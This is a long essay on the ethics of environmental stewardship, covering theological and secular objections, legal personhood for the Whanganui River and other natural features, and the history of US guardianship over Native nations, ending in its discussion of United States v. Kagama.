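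Attfield, in *Reply to Christopher Southgate*, calls the resource objection unhistorical because there is a long tradition of stewards who valued other creatures for their own sake. Palmer's objection also conflates two things that Bauckham distinguishes in the Hebrew text, the right to farm land and rule over animals. He thinks "stewardship" is a fair name for the human right to farm land that belongs to God. Outside the first chapter of Genesis, the verb for ruling over animals almost always has people as its object, and he takes it to mean care and to exclude use. On his reading, a farmer can be a steward of his field, but he rules over his ox as a king rules over a subject. This is better for the ox, though how much better depends on how the farmer rules.

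Attfield's reply succeeds against the claim that stewards must see nature as mere stock. But it doesn't show that they owe nature anything, and his own theory of ethics makes that harder to show. In *Environmental Ethics and the Need for Theory* (2023), he uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A society can choose Depletion, which gives everyone a very high quality of life for a hundred years and a much lower one from then on, or Conservation, which gives everyone a decent but less lavish life indefinitely.

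Almost everybody thinks Conservation is the better choice, but it is hard to say whom Depletion would harm. Policies on transport, housing and schools affect who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a hundred years, Conservation and Depletion would have produced entirely different people. Those living in a depleted world couldn't complain that Conservation would have made their lives better, because under Conservation they would never have been born.

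Attfield follows Parfit in concluding that Depletion is wrong anyway, and that "not all obligations are owed to anyone at all". He thinks a similar problem arises with animals that people bring into existence, such as those bred for factory farms. So a steward of Attfield's kind may have strict duties regarding the creatures and people of the next century without owing those duties to any of them. This leaves much of what the steward protects without a claim against him, though it doesn't bring back the view of nature as a resource. Animals alive now are in a better position, since there is no doubt about which ones he would be harming.

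### Goats as gardeners

Lovelock objected that people don't know enough to be stewards. He compared appointing humans to look after the earth with appointing goats as gardeners.

His argument depends on his Gaia theory, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. He and Andrew Watson illustrated this in 1983 with an imaginary planet that grows only dark and pale daisies. When its sun is weak, the dark daisies do best because they absorb more heat, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun grows stronger, the pale daisies take over and reflect more of its light, which cools the planet. The temperature stays fairly steady without anyone managing it.

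Lovelock argued that if the earth works in anything like this way, stewards would be trying to do a job that Gaia has done for more than three billion years and does better. He granted that stewardship might make some sense if the theory was wrong. Bauckham reports that most conventional scientists remained sceptical of the theory, but he doesn't think the objection depends on it. Palmer reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument, that a steward has to understand what he is managing, and nobody understands ecosystems or the atmosphere as a good steward understands an estate or a sum of money.

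Village gives an example from Hawaii. Rats from visiting ships infested the sugar cane, so the planters brought in mongooses to eat them. But rats come out at night and mongooses hunt by day, so the mongooses ate the native birds instead.

In *Beyond Stewardship*, Vena (2009) thinks managerial control is impossible because humans live inside the ecosystems they are trying to manage and depend on them. He considers this a deeper problem than ignorance.

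Attfield answers that stewardship doesn't require managing everything. A steward can manage some natural resources but can also leave a place alone. Bauckham points out that the ambition to control the whole earth is modern. Medieval Christians who read about dominion in Genesis thought of farming, hunting, building and mining. Many Christians who call themselves stewards today mean only that people should protect nature from people. Bauckham compares this to telling a child to tidy a room that is untidy only because the child is in it. He finds this modest view attractive but doubts that Genesis means so little.

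The modest version survives Lovelock's objection, because people can wreck things they couldn't run. Nobody needs to understand how a reef works to have a duty not to dynamite it. Ignorance is a good reason for caution. A trustee who can't make sense of an investment should leave it alone or take advice, and a hopeless one should resign. Humanity can't resign, however, because people would go on affecting the climate whatever they called themselves.

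### Planetary stewardship

Some scientists want stewardship on the scale that Lovelock called hubris. In 2011 the chemist Will Steffen and colleagues argued that people had become a geophysical force. One of those colleagues, Paul Crutzen, had popularised the name "Anthropocene" for an age in which humans alter the whole planet. As Baumgartner recounts, the group thought humanity now had a duty to keep the earth as hospitable as it had been for the previous 12,000 years. They wanted people to become active stewards of their own life-support system.

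Much of this programme is restraint. Steffen and several of his co-authors also worked on "planetary boundaries", limits on things like carbon dioxide in the air and fertiliser in rivers. People can stay within a limit without running the system behind it. In a 2018 paper on the risk of a "Hothouse Earth", Steffen and others called for stewardship of the entire Earth System. But Lovelock could have accepted most of the measures they listed first, which were cutting carbon emissions and protecting the forests and soils that absorb carbon.

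But the 2011 paper also raised the concern that restraint might come too late, and suggested considering geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. The best-known method would put sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Because the particles fall out within a year or two, people would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for centuries. If they stopped, the warming the particles had been masking would arrive within a decade or two. In Lovelock's apt description of this sort of future, people would spend their lives in drudgery, doing work that Gaia used to do for them, and would always be wondering which nation or international body they could trust to do it.

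His record was not quite consistent. In 2007, a year after he published his warning that people were no more fit to tend the earth than goats are to tend a garden, he was frightened enough to propose an intervention himself. In a letter to *Nature*, he and Chris Rapley suggested that large vertical pipes in the ocean could pump nutrients to the surface, where algae would grow and take up carbon. They described this as helping the earth to cure itself.

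Baumgartner separates cautious planetary stewardship from a "Promethean" kind, and notes that Steffen and Crutzen were much warier about engineering the planet than some of the others he discusses. The ecologist Erle Ellis, for example, wrote that "the environment will be what we make it". Baumgartner compares the Promethean stewards with believers who do nothing about the environment because they expect God to step in; both rely on a rescue that nobody can test in advance.

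So the managerial objection holds against Promethean stewardship but mostly fails against the cautious kind. Planetary stewardship also raises the problem of who "humanity" is. Baumgartner cites Jeremy Baskin's complaint that talk of the Anthropocene treats a small part of humanity as the whole. In *Stewardship in the Anthropocene*, Tengö, Enqvist and colleagues (2024) likewise write that industrialisation, colonisation and global capitalism vastly extended the power of "(some) humans". A subsistence farmer in Chad, for example, has done very little to the climate and would not be in charge of the sulphur.

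Baumgartner points out that only large and powerful bodies, such as states and companies, could carry out geoengineering. He therefore wants humanity to act as a group through fair international institutions, but these hardly exist. In 2022, in Baja California, an American entrepreneur named Luke Iseman took it upon himself to release two weather balloons carrying a trivial amount of sulphur dioxide. He did not ask or tell the Mexican government beforehand, and it announced a ban on such experiments the following January.

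### Above the other creatures

Bauckham's main criticism is that stewardship is purely "vertical", with God at the top, humans in the middle and everything else at the bottom. In this view, people care for the rest of creation and receive no care from it, although they depend on plants, soil and insects for every meal. In *Rediscovering the community of creation* he contrasts this with Psalm 104, in which each creature has the home God gave it and humans are one species among many.

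The American forester Aldo Leopold made a secular version of the same complaint in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He wanted people to stop being conquerors of the land and become its "plain" members and citizens. *The Science and Ethics of Stewardship* (Koutnik, 2017) uses as an epigraph a line in which Leopold contrasts land as "slave and servant" with land as a "collective organism". He thought conquerors eventually fail because they assume they know what makes the community work and which of its members are worthless.

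In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood explained how this sort of superiority sustains itself. She argued that Western thinkers had sorted the world into pairs such as reason and nature, man and woman, master and slave. The superior side exaggerates its difference from the other and treats it as a means to an end. It also overlooks the other's work, so a master who relies on others for his meals thinks of himself as independent. If Plumwood is right, a conscientious steward can still be a master in this sense, because he sees what he does for the land and overlooks what the land does for him. Plumwood had unusual reason to take this seriously, because in 1985 a crocodile pulled her from a riverbank in northern Australia and rolled her underwater three times before she got away, and she later wrote that she was shocked to find that she was food.

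In *Reading Scripture in an age of ecological disaster*, Bauckham accepts human rule over other creatures but calls it "hierarchy qualified by community", citing the law for kings in Deuteronomy 17. An Israelite king had to come from among his own people. He couldn't collect horses, wives or gold, and he had to keep a copy of the law and read it daily so that he didn't think himself better than everyone else. A human who thought of animals as such a king thought of his people would be their fellow creature, with a job to do. But the king still gave the orders, and Deuteronomy contains no procedure for his subjects to remove him.

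Moving away from human-centred ethics can also go too far. Leopold judged an action right if it tended to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole living community. By that test, one rare orchid might matter more than one of eight billion people. The philosopher Tom Regan called this "environmental fascism", though Callicott, Leopold's chief defender, later replied that people keep their older and stronger duties to one another. Simmons observes that ethicists were rejecting this land ethic as misanthropic at the same time as they were rejecting stewardship for putting humans at the centre.

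He draws three lessons from the coincidence. Christians should accept that other creatures matter in their own right while still giving priority to human interests. They should base that priority partly on people's willingness to accept that other creatures matter. And they should stop relying on a single model, such as stewardship, for all of environmental ethics. The second lesson, the least familiar, makes human priority depend partly on human conduct, which raises the question of who decides when people have forfeited it.

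### Instructions that the steward interprets

Even a humble and well-informed steward needs to know what he is supposed to do. In 1991 a Church of England report described people as "stewards, tenants, curators, trustees or guardians" of the world. These roles allow different things, since a tenant farmer may plough the field, while a curator is expected to preserve what is in his care.

Bauckham shows that interpretations of stewardship differ widely. Hale thought nature would run wild without human correction. Many modern Christians think a steward should let it run wild. Some enthusiasts for biotechnology find in Genesis a mandate to direct evolution. The meaning of stewardship also varies among ecologists and conservationists, and Mathevet, Bousquet and Raymond (2018), in *The concept of stewardship in sustainability science and conservation biology*, connect this variation with people's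 political ideologies and ethical values. The environmentalist Bill McKibben has complained that the idea gives too little guidance. Attfield replies that stewardship was never meant to be a detailed ethic. He treats it as a way for people to understand their place in the world, and has written separately about what they should do.

That's a reasonable division of labour for a philosopher. It is less reassuring if the steward fills in the details, because a steward who interprets his own instructions will seldom find that he has broken them.

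Religious stewards at least believe that someone else will check on their work. Bauckham thinks responsibility to God is the main point of stewardship, and that writers who leave God out deprive the idea of most of its meaning. Attfield thinks people answer for their care of the natural world either to God or to "the community of moral agents". But he conceded in a letter to Times Higher Education that a secular belief in stewardship "lacks metaphysical grounds and matching motivations", and that belief in God supplies both rather better.

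Welchman thinks secular stewards can find the motivation to look after nature in their own characters. Welchman (1999) argued that good stewards need benevolence and loyalty above all, and that these virtues do move people to act. She focused on virtues partly because philosophers dispute whether reasoning alone can do so. In 2012 she also responded to the objection that talk of stewardship is empty unless a creator appoints the stewards and holds them accountable. She maintained that such talk describes a morally decent way of treating the environment.

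She is probably right that character does more than doctrine to keep a meadow in good condition. But the people of Nowheresville were benevolent and still had no rights, and a steward's goodness protects the creatures in his care only as long as he remains good.

Attfield's community of moral agents can do more, at least when the steward is one person or one government. Neighbours can sue a farmer who poisons a stream, as the public could over Mono Lake. This works because the people judging are not the people who did the damage. When the steward is humanity as a whole, the community of moral agents is also humanity, so it is judging itself, and future people can't take part. Believers have an outside judge in God, but on most accounts he gives his verdict at the end, and until then people interpret his instructions for themselves.

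### Citizens, kin and partners

Critics of stewardship have offered several replacements. Hargrove (2011), in *Stewardship vs. citizenship*, prefers "environmental citizenship", which he thinks will reach people outside Judaism, Christianity and Islam who might find stewardship colonising. The term also usefully separates what people want as consumers from what they think is right as citizens. Someone may buy cheap timber and still vote to protect the forest it came from, and Hargrove complains that economists who advise governments tend to count only the purchase.

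Hargrove also says that "dominion" originally meant something close to what "stewardship" means now. After translators rendered it into European languages, people confused it with domination, and they adopted "stewardship" to recover the older sense. If he is right, changing the word has already failed once to escape the bad reputation of human power, and changing it to "citizenship" might fail too.

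Leopold's description of people as plain citizens of the land community isn't very accurate. A wolf can't vote, sue or stand for office as a fellow citizen can, and human citizens will decide whether there are to be any wolves. Leopold, who hunted all his life and wrote the standard textbook on managing game, knew this. He was asking for modesty from people who would keep their power.

Horan and others prefer the Franciscan idea of kinship with all creatures. It addresses Plumwood's complaint directly, since it is hard to think of oneself as wholly separate from one's relations. As a Christian and an ecologist, Village applauds the idea, but he worries that it replaces one fantasy with another. He says people can't look after the planet, have probably never lived in harmony with it, and thrive by turning other creatures' homes into farms and towns. He thinks wildlife presenters are generally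 wrong to warn that every extinction threatens human survival. He fears that people will let the iiwi, a nectar-feeding Hawaiian bird, die out because they could manage perfectly well without it.

Lovelock suggested partnership with the earth. The Earth Bible project, a group of biblical scholars based in Adelaide, speaks of "mutual custodianship", in which, according to the University of Exeter, the earth sustains people and people try to sustain it in return. Both proposals correct stewardship's assumption that people are the stronger party. Humans have enormous power over elephants but very little over the carbon cycle, on which their lives depend, and they may well be the weaker party in relation to the whole planet.

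But business partners can complain to each other, renegotiate or leave. According to one of the Earth Bible principles, the earth actively resists injustice, and Lovelock warned that it might shift into a state in which people couldn't live. A flood after loggers have stripped a hillside looks a little like resistance, but it usually drowns people in the valley rather than the loggers who profited, so it isn't much of a substitute for a complaint.

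The Orthodox theologian John Zizioulas instead calls humans the priests of creation, who offer it to God in worship. His proposal makes nature sacred but still places people between it and God.

Each of these alternatives may change how people behave, which would matter a good deal, but none of them reduces the power people have. The idea of stewardship has the minor advantage of making that power explicit, so one can at least ask who is supposed to check it.

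### If somebody could dismiss the steward

Suppose a county puts a warden in charge of a marsh. An independent board can inspect her work, hear complaints from anyone and dismiss her. She drains part of the marsh to please duck hunters, and the bitterns, which nest in the reeds, begin to disappear.

The warden's position would be the same if she were called the bitterns' cousin instead of their steward, or if wardens in the Middle Ages turned out to have managed serfs. Palmer's complaint about slavery is mainly an objection to the word "steward". Her complaint about absent owners is more serious, but having a board answers it. The board also settles most of the worry about instructions, because the warden no longer makes the final decision about what "looking after the marsh" means. If the board's rules name the bitterns as beneficiaries, she can't treat them as a resource for hunters.

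The board offers less protection against ignorance. Perhaps nobody knows why the bitterns are leaving, and a new warden might do no better. But the board can order the warden to stop draining while someone finds out, which should make her mistakes smaller and easier to reverse. This safeguard fails if she does something irreversible. For example, a board that dismissed the people running a sulphur programme would still need someone to take over immediately.

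Bauckham and Plumwood object to the structure itself, which the board does not change. The bitterns still rank below the warden, and now they rank below the board too. They can't sit on it, and whoever complains on their behalf will be a human with their own views about bitterns. Still, in Pettit's terms, the warden can no longer interfere with them with impunity, so her power over them has changed even though her rank has not. A county can set up such a board for a marsh, but nobody except God is in a position to set one up for humanity.

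## The Whanganui River and its appointed guardians

Anyone may complain to the county's board about the marsh, but only in their own name. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving forests, rivers and oceans legal rights, with human guardians to go to court on their behalf. New Zealand did something close to this for the Whanganui River in 2017, although the idea there owed more to Māori who count the river as an ancestor than to Stone.

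### Stone's three conditions

Stone thought that nobody has a legal right until some public authority is prepared to review actions that go against that right. For a thing to hold rights, he argued, it must also be able to start a legal action itself, the court must take injury to it into account, and any remedy must be for its benefit.

He explained this with two imaginary societies that allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a man who has beaten his slave and collect the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue for himself and collect damages for his own pain. Both laws discourage beatings, but only the second gives the slave a right.

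Under the common law, a polluted stream, like the first slave, could not sue for itself. Only a landowner downstream could sue, and he might not care, or might depend on the polluting mill for his living. If he did sue, the court weighed his losses against the mill's costs and ignored the harm to the fish. If he won money, he did not have to spend any of it on the stream. Stone imagined a mill that did $10,000 of damage to a stream every year but only $3,000 to the landowners along it. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the mill's owner would save money by paying the landowners and continuing to pollute. The public trust doctrine has since allowed Californians to sue over Mono Lake, but on their own behalf rather than the lake's.

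Stone answered the objection that a stream can't speak by pointing out that companies, infants and universities can't speak in court either, and lawyers speak for them. He modelled his proposal on the guardianship of adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. Someone who thought a river was in danger would ask a court to appoint a guardian, perhaps an environmental group. The guardian could inspect the river, speak for it at hearings and sue polluters for the cost of dredging and restocking it. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest.

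Holders of these rights would not win every case. Stone described a nuclear power station that would save a million households a dollar a year each, but whose warm water would kill a rare kind of sea urchin. Cooling the water would use up the saving. He suggested the company might instead establish an urchin colony elsewhere. That could be fair compensation if the ocean is the injured party, but it would not help the urchins that died.

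Stone hoped to influence a case then before the US Supreme Court, in which the Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in a Californian valley. The club lost by four votes to three in April 1972. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, cited Stone and argued that the valley itself should have been the plaintiff.

### A claim older than Stone's

The Whanganui runs for about 290 kilometres from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. Since 1840, when many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, the Māori tribes, or iwi, who live along the river have maintained that they never willingly gave it up. New Zealanders still call their government "the Crown".

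The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* includes a long list of admissions by the Crown. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed the weirs in which the iwi caught eels and lampreys, so that steamboats could pass, and people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A law of 1903 declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The Crown and others dug large amounts of gravel out of the river without paying compensation. Later the Crown diverted the headwaters for the hydroelectric Tongariro Power Scheme without consulting the iwi.

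The iwi petitioned Parliament in the nineteenth century, and between 1938 and 1962 they pursued their claim through a series of courts and a royal commission. They thought of the river as one whole, but English law required them to claim title to its bed. Several courts found that they had held the bed in 1840 under their own customs, but they lost in the end. Like Stone's downstream landowner, they could complain about what had happened to the river only as damage to property.

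Whanganui iwi took their claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty, and reached a settlement with the Crown in August 2014. RNZ's *When a river became a person* (2017) shows members of the iwi singing in the public galleries as Parliament passed the settlement bill on 15 March 2017.

### The river's new position

Under section 12 of the Act, the river is "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and all its "physical and metaphysical elements". Section 14 makes this whole, called Te Awa Tupua, a legal person. Treating the river and its tributaries as one person avoids a problem that worried Stone, which is that if each stream had its own guardian, a polluter who defeated one guardian in court might face the same case again from the guardian of the larger river.

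Te Pou Tupua, the office that acts and speaks for the river, is made up of two people. The iwi nominate one, the government nominates the other, and they jointly appoint both. The guardians must act in the river's interests and follow four values set out in the Act. Roughly, these are that the river sustains life, that it is one whole from mountains to sea, that the iwi have an inalienable connection with it and responsibility to it, and that its many streams and communities work together for its health.

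A three-member group advises the guardians. A larger group of up to 17 people writes a strategy for the river. Its members include people appointed by councils, the iwi and Genesis Energy, the company that runs the hydroelectric scheme.

The settlement provided NZ$80 million for the iwi and NZ$30 million for a fund to support the river's health. The river holds the fund and the guardians administer it, awarding the Crown's contribution through competitive applications. Parliament also transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, and the guardians cannot sell or mortgage them.

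The river now meets all three of Stone's conditions, at least on paper. The guardians can sue in its name, and any damages would belong to it. Officials making decisions under the main laws that affect it must "recognise and provide for" its status and values, though they keep the discretion to decide against it.

Section 63 addresses the risk that the river's guardians might agree to a project that harms it. Under the Resource Management Act, New Zealand's main planning law since 1991, a council deciding whether to allow a project normally disregards its effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing. But if the river's guardians agree to a project, the council must still consider every effect on the river, though it may approve the project anyway. A will theorist may find it strange to protect a right-holder from its own representative's consent, but it makes sense if rights exist to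 protect interests.

### Everything but the water

Parliament did not give the river ownership of its water. Sections 16 and 46 leave existing rights to water, fish and plants unchanged, and nobody needs the guardians' consent to take water from the river, dam it, divert it or discharge waste into it. A council may, but need not, decide that the guardians are affected by an application, which would give them a say. Existing permits and private property rights continue. Where the riverbed lies in a national park or reserve, the same officials still manage it.

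The power to decide who may use the water matters more to the river than ownership of its bed. The government could still say that it withheld nothing, because it has long held that nobody owns flowing water. The iwi had insisted for more than a century that the river was indivisible. Parliament agreed with them in section 12, but in section 16 it divided the river into bed, water and fish.

The division is easiest to see in the migration of young longfin eels. Te Ao Māori News' *Whānau safeguard longfin eels amid resource law shift* (2026) describes how the eels cross some 5,000 kilometres of the Pacific and swim up the Whanganui until the outlet of a hydroelectric dam stops them. The law requires the power companies to trap and move the eels, so people have to carry them past a break in the indivisible river.

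### Guardians who are relatives

The best-known saying of the Whanganui people is "I am the River and the River is me", and Parliament included it among the four values. The guardianship that goes with it is called *kaitiakitanga*, from the Māori *tiaki*, to guard or look after. Māori genealogies can include rivers and mountains as well as people, so a guardian may be looking after an older relative. A spirit or an ancestor can also be a guardian and may look after the people.

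This differs from most stewardship traditions, in which someone entrusts nature to humans and they answer to him for it. The Māori scholar and Anglican minister Māori Marsden, writing with Te Aroha Henare in 1992, objected to translating *kaitiakitanga* as "stewardship" because a steward guards someone else's property and because the word suggests a master and servant. New Zealand's planning law nevertheless defined *kaitiakitanga* as including "the ethic of stewardship".

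The wording of the 2017 Act is better on this point. Section 71 acknowledges that the iwi have a responsibility *to* the river, not merely regarding it, so if they neglected it, they would be letting down a relative rather than mismanaging an asset.

Hemopereki Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, makes a more political objection. He thinks the Act turns Māori values into tools of environmental stewardship when they should be a source of authority. The Crown can praise Māori as good carers for the river, consult them, and still make the decisions. For Simon, real change would mean returning authority to Māori and governing by their philosophies. His charge that the settlement is mainly symbolic seems too strong, since the iwi gained a large sum of money and a real share in choosing the guardians. But he is right that the state kept control of the water, which the iwi fought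 over for decades.

Other Māori leaders put less weight on rights. When the Ngāti Maru iwi signed an agreement with a regional council about a different river, the Waitara, their leader Anaru Marshall said, "It's not rights, it's responsibilities". Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi and council in Taranaki partnering to restore Waitara River* (2026) also quotes the council's chair, who called the arrangement "shared stewardship". But people who feel responsible for a river can't do much for it if someone else controls how much water is in it, so these responsibilities soon raise the question of rights again.

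Guardianship usually raises a worry about the ward's status, but here the guardians had lost status. The Crown apologised for undermining the ability of the iwi to exercise their customary rights and responsibilities, and so to express their *mana*, roughly their authority and standing. A river can't be anybody's inferior on Kolodny's account, but people can be when the state has stopped them from looking after their own ancestor.

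### Since 2017

The first guardians were Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira, a tribal historian. They took office for a three-year term at a pre-dawn ceremony at the river (Scoop, *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua*). Turia stepped down in 2021 and Keria Ponga replaced her (RNZ, *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*, 2021). The head of the iwi's trust told Waatea News that the guardians' role was to make sure everyone who makes decisions about the river knows its values (*Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa*, 2021). This role is closer to advocacy than to the lawsuits Stone had in mind.

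The trust itself, Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, has done much of the more visible work. The Department of Conservation's *Mouri Tūroa* (2025) describes the trust's four-year project to reduce soil erosion, improve the water and restore wildlife across the river's catchment. The trust has also used a part of the Act that protects customary activities. Every January, descendants of the river tribes paddle down the Whanganui for two weeks, and tourists and jet boats had increasingly got in their way. The trust now closes stretches of the river to everyone else for up to three days at a time, according to Te Ao Māori News' *'The only noise is ourselves'* (2026). This is one of the clearest powers anyone has used under the Act, and it belongs to the iwi rather than to the river.

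Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral researcher at Yale, spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, including tribal leaders, farmers, foresters, councillors and members of parliament. He told Te Ao Māori News, in *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026), that the Act's most significant effects so far were part of a slow cultural shift. Council officials were reconsidering what they owed the river, and some farmers of European descent were rethinking how they used land and water, a few of them reluctantly. He stressed that these findings were preliminary. Interviews like these can show how people talk about a river, but they can't establish whether the water is cleaner, or whether the Act changed people's minds or coincided with a change already under way.

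New Zealand is replacing its planning law, which has exposed a weakness in the river's position. Much of the 2017 Act governs how officials use their powers under other laws, so its force depends on what Parliament writes into the new ones. Marshall has the same worry about the Waitara agreements and asked what his iwi would do if the government removed them: "start again?" The river has an immunity against its guardians, who can't sell its bed, but not against Parliament, which can amend or repeal the Act by majority vote.

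### A mountain, the Ganges and a lagoon

Parliament used the same model for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the North Island's west coast, in a law it passed unanimously in January 2025. The Crown had confiscated the mountain from Māori in 1865. The mountain is now a legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua, and owns itself. A body of eight people speaks for it, four chosen by the local iwi and four appointed by the minister of conservation. The land remains a national park, open to the public. The settlement included no money because the iwi had received money in separate settlements.

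A case in India shows how badly the choice of guardian can go. On 20 March 2017, five days after the vote in New Zealand, the High Court of Uttarakhand state declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. Indian law already treated Hindu deities as persons who own property through human managers, and many Hindus regard both rivers as goddesses. The court put the rivers in the care of three officials, including the state's chief secretary, who runs its civil service, and its advocate general.

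The state promptly appealed, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. The state had argued that the rivers flow through several other states, which Uttarakhand had no power to govern, and asked whether flood victims could now sue the chief secretary. These were fair objections, but the state's own officials were supposed to speak for the rivers. In 1972, Stone had warned about this sort of appointment. He noted that the US Department of the Interior already looked after public land but also had to please many other interests, which made a guardian from outside the government especially valuable.

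Spain went furthest in letting people other than appointed guardians act for a natural feature. In the Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon on the south-east coast, fertiliser from nearby farms fed so much algae that the water ran short of oxygen. Thousands of dead fish washed ashore in 2019. More than 600,000 people signed a petition to give the lagoon rights, and parliament did so in 2022. The law sets up committees to look after the lagoon, but it also lets anyone sue in the lagoon's name and recover the full cost of the case if they win. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

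A negligent or captured guardian does much less damage under this arrangement, because someone else can always step in. The arrangement also lets a stranger from Madrid speak for the lagoon as readily as a fisherman who has worked on it all his life, which would make little sense to anyone who thinks guardianship comes from kinship. Stone preferred a single guardian, with room for others to join a case. He feared that if anybody could sue, a group that lost would reorganise under a new name and try again.

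### Deciding what a river wants

The usual objection to these schemes is that a river doesn't want anything, so the guardian just makes a decision and attributes it to the river. Stone answered that his lawn lets him know when it needs water by turning yellow and losing its spring. He wrote that he was surer of this than the attorney general could be about whether "the United States" wants to appeal a court's decision.

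People who live beside a river can learn to read signs of this kind. Richard Niania, a guardian and tribal historian at Te Reinga, on another North Island river, looks for a green moss that sways in clean, gentle water. His people call it the hair of Hinekorako, their matriarch, and when it disappears he takes it as her warning that the water is in trouble. He also knows that fat eels mean clean water and stable banks. This knowledge can be lost. According to Te Ao Māori News, his grandfather could name 25 kinds of eel at Te Reinga, the next generation could name nine, and Niania remembers only one.

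Signs like these show that a river is unwell, and Stone's reply is enough for a guardian who wants to stop someone poisoning it. It works less well when a guardian has to choose between different futures for a river. A lawn needs watering only if it is to remain a lawn. If its owner left it alone, it might become a meadow and eventually a wood, and the yellow grass doesn't show which of these would be best for it. The Whanganui Act doesn't settle such choices either. Its definition of "health and well-being" includes social, cultural and economic health, so a guardian could sincerely conclude that a busier port was good for the river.

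Simon complains that the river becomes a legal subject only through human proxies. That would be equally true if Māori had full authority over it, because people would still have to speak for it. His stronger point is about who chooses the proxies and who can overrule them. The 2017 Act's appointment rules are reasonably careful, since neither the government nor the iwi can fill both posts alone. The guardians must also report to the iwi, and the Auditor-General audits their accounts.

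Stone admitted in a footnote that a guardian is especially hard to supervise when no human beneficiary has a selfish reason to keep watch. He suggested that the attorney general might supervise such guardians, as with charities. The Whanganui guardians are watched more closely than that, because thousands of people along the river regard its injuries as their own. But those people and the government also have interests of their own.

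The permits to divert the headwaters run until 2039. Before then, the guardians will have to take a position on how much water the power company should give back. The eels clearly need a way past the dam, but that need doesn't determine how much electricity New Zealand should give up to provide one.

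## Native nations as wards of the United States

Unlike a river, the Native nations of North America could object to having a guardian. They did so in treaty talks, petitions and lawsuits, but the United States came to treat them as its wards anyway. They had long governed themselves, and those that accepted American protection by treaty generally thought they were gaining an ally. The federal government made itself their guardian in stages, largely through its own courts, and still holds that role. Its conduct provides almost two centuries of evidence about how a self-appointed guardian uses its power.

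### The Cherokee go to court

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a legislature, courts and schools, on land the United States had guaranteed them by treaty. Georgia claimed the same land. Between 1828 and 1830 its legislature divided Cherokee territory among the state's counties, annulled Cherokee laws and ordered a survey so that Georgians could win the land in a lottery. The governor posted an armed guard at the gold mines. The Cherokee asked President Andrew Jackson for the protection the treaties promised, and he answered that he had no power to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws against them.

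The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on their land. Georgia sent no lawyer to the hearing, and had recently hanged a Cherokee named Corn Tassel in defiance of a writ from the chief justice. The decision in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831) depended on whether the Cherokee could sue in the Supreme Court at all. The Constitution allowed it to hear cases between an American state and a foreign state. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that the Cherokee were a state, capable of managing their own affairs, but denied that they were a foreign one. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that if the Cherokee had rights, this was not the court in which to assert them.

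Marshall offered the comparison to a ward as one reason among several, and it was a poor one. A child who can't sue has an adult to sue for her. The Cherokee's guardian was Jackson's government, which had just refused to help them, so they couldn't sue and had no guardian willing to sue for them.

The Cherokee got a hearing the following year through the case of Samuel Worcester, a white missionary who lived among them without the licence that Georgia now required. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Georgia Guard arrested him three times, the last time after he had come home to console his wife over their daughter's death. A Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. He could appeal, and the Cherokee Nation hired his lawyers.

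In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall took a much higher view of the Cherokee. An early treaty had given Congress the right of "managing all their affairs". He read this as a clause about trade, and thought it inconceivable that the Cherokee had used it to sign away their self-government. They had accepted American protection, but "protection does not imply the destruction of the protected". He wrote that a weak state may take the protection of a stronger one without ceasing to be a state. Georgia's laws therefore had no force in Cherokee country.

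On this second account, the Cherokee were less like a child with a guardian than like Monaco, which long relied on France for protection while governing itself. The ruling did the Cherokee little good at the time. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's land, and in 1838 American soldiers rounded up most of the nation and sent it west. Perhaps 4,000 people died in the camps and on the journey.

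### Power from weakness

Later judges often described tribes as wards rather than as protected states. In 1871 Congress declared that it would make no more treaties with tribes and began to govern them by statute, though it left existing treaties in force. Ten years later a Lakota man named Crow Dog killed a chief, Spotted Tail. The two families settled the matter in the Lakota way, for $600, eight horses and a blanket, but a court in Dakota Territory still sentenced Crow Dog to hang. The Supreme Court freed him in 1883 because no statute gave American courts power over a crime by one Indian against another on a reservation, and Congress passed such a statute in 1885.

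In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the new law in a case about a killing at the Hoopa Valley reservation in California. Justice Samuel Miller could find no clause in the Constitution that gave Congress the power to pass the new law. Congress could regulate commerce with the tribes, but he did not think this covered a law against murder. He based the power on wardship instead. The tribes "are the wards of the nation", he wrote, and from their weakness, "so largely due to the course of dealing of the Federal Government with them", arose "the duty of protection, and with it the power".

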